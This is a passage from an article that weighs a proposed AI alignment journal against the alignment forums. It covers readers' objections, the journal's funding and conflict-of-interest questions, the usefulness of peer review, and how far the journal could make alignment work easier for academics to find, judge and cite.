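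Another reader thought the first announcement was written more for LessWrong users than for academics, citing phrases such as "key bets" and "counterfactually positive impact". Riedel said the team tended to talk this way and promised more conventional wording. This is a small point, but the team was trying to reach academics and hadn't noticed that its wording might put them off.

Others worried about poor AI-written submissions. Riedel expected editors to reject these by hand at first and was unsure how soon they would need software. Riedel pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal run largely by volunteers, which had apparently not been overwhelmed even though authors could easily avoid its fee. An alignment journal may fare worse, given the flood of submissions to arXiv.

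Someone also asked what would happen if AI companies offered the journal money, hoping to make tests of their models' abilities more prestigious to publish. Riedel thought company funding wasn't worth the risk of bias, but was willing to consider donations from individual employees. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year, with extra support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Refusing company money wouldn't remove every conflict of interest, because some of the board and advisers work for AI companies. In April, the founders had not yet settled their conflict-of-interest policy.

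An older doubt is whether peer review is useful. In the comments on *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, an earlier proposal, someone who had written a few physics papers said the only useful thing a reviewer had ever told them was that an equation contained a typo. The new journal's founders hope to get better reviews by paying reviewers and matching them carefully to papers. This may work for a small number of papers, but the founders can't yet show that their reviewers would agree with each other more than NeurIPS reviewers do.

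### Which entry costs the journal could lower

The journal's papers will be free and have stable identifiers, so academics should find them more easily through Google Scholar than they would forum posts. Library databases that select journals by hand may take longer to include them. Responding to a paper could be harder than responding to a forum post. The ODYSSEY organisers didn't host public comments because they couldn't moderate them, and suggested that authors post a link on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum instead. While a paper is under review, academics can volunteer as reviewers without needing karma.

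Reviewers can make authors define their terms and mention related work, and the reviewer abstract gives outside readers a second explanation of the paper. But the editors choose papers for their value to alignment researchers, so many papers will still assume a lot of background.

A newcomer judging a paper will know that specialists have read it and will see some of their reservations. But the field is small, and many reviewers may share the authors' assumptions. How much an outside reader gains will depend on whether editors actually recruit people from other disciplines.

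Academics could cite the journal's papers with almost no difficulty, because each will have named authors, a fixed text and a recognised form of review.

Academics in the right disciplines would gain a journal whose editors know the subject, and they wouldn't have to put a paper into the journal's format until it was accepted. Riedel hopes eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. But a new journal has no reputation with hiring committees, and authors give up the chance to publish the same work somewhere better known. A tenured professor can take that risk more easily than a postdoc.

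The journal can do little about existing forum posts. Suppose only one in twenty of the roughly two thousand posts on the Alignment Forum by 2021 deserved to become a paper. At 25 papers a year, the journal would need four years to publish them all and $300,000 to pay reviewers, at $3,000 per paper. Their authors would first have to write the papers, which the journal doesn't pay for. It would also reject many of the introductions and research agendas that newcomers read first, so academics will still have to go to the forums for those.
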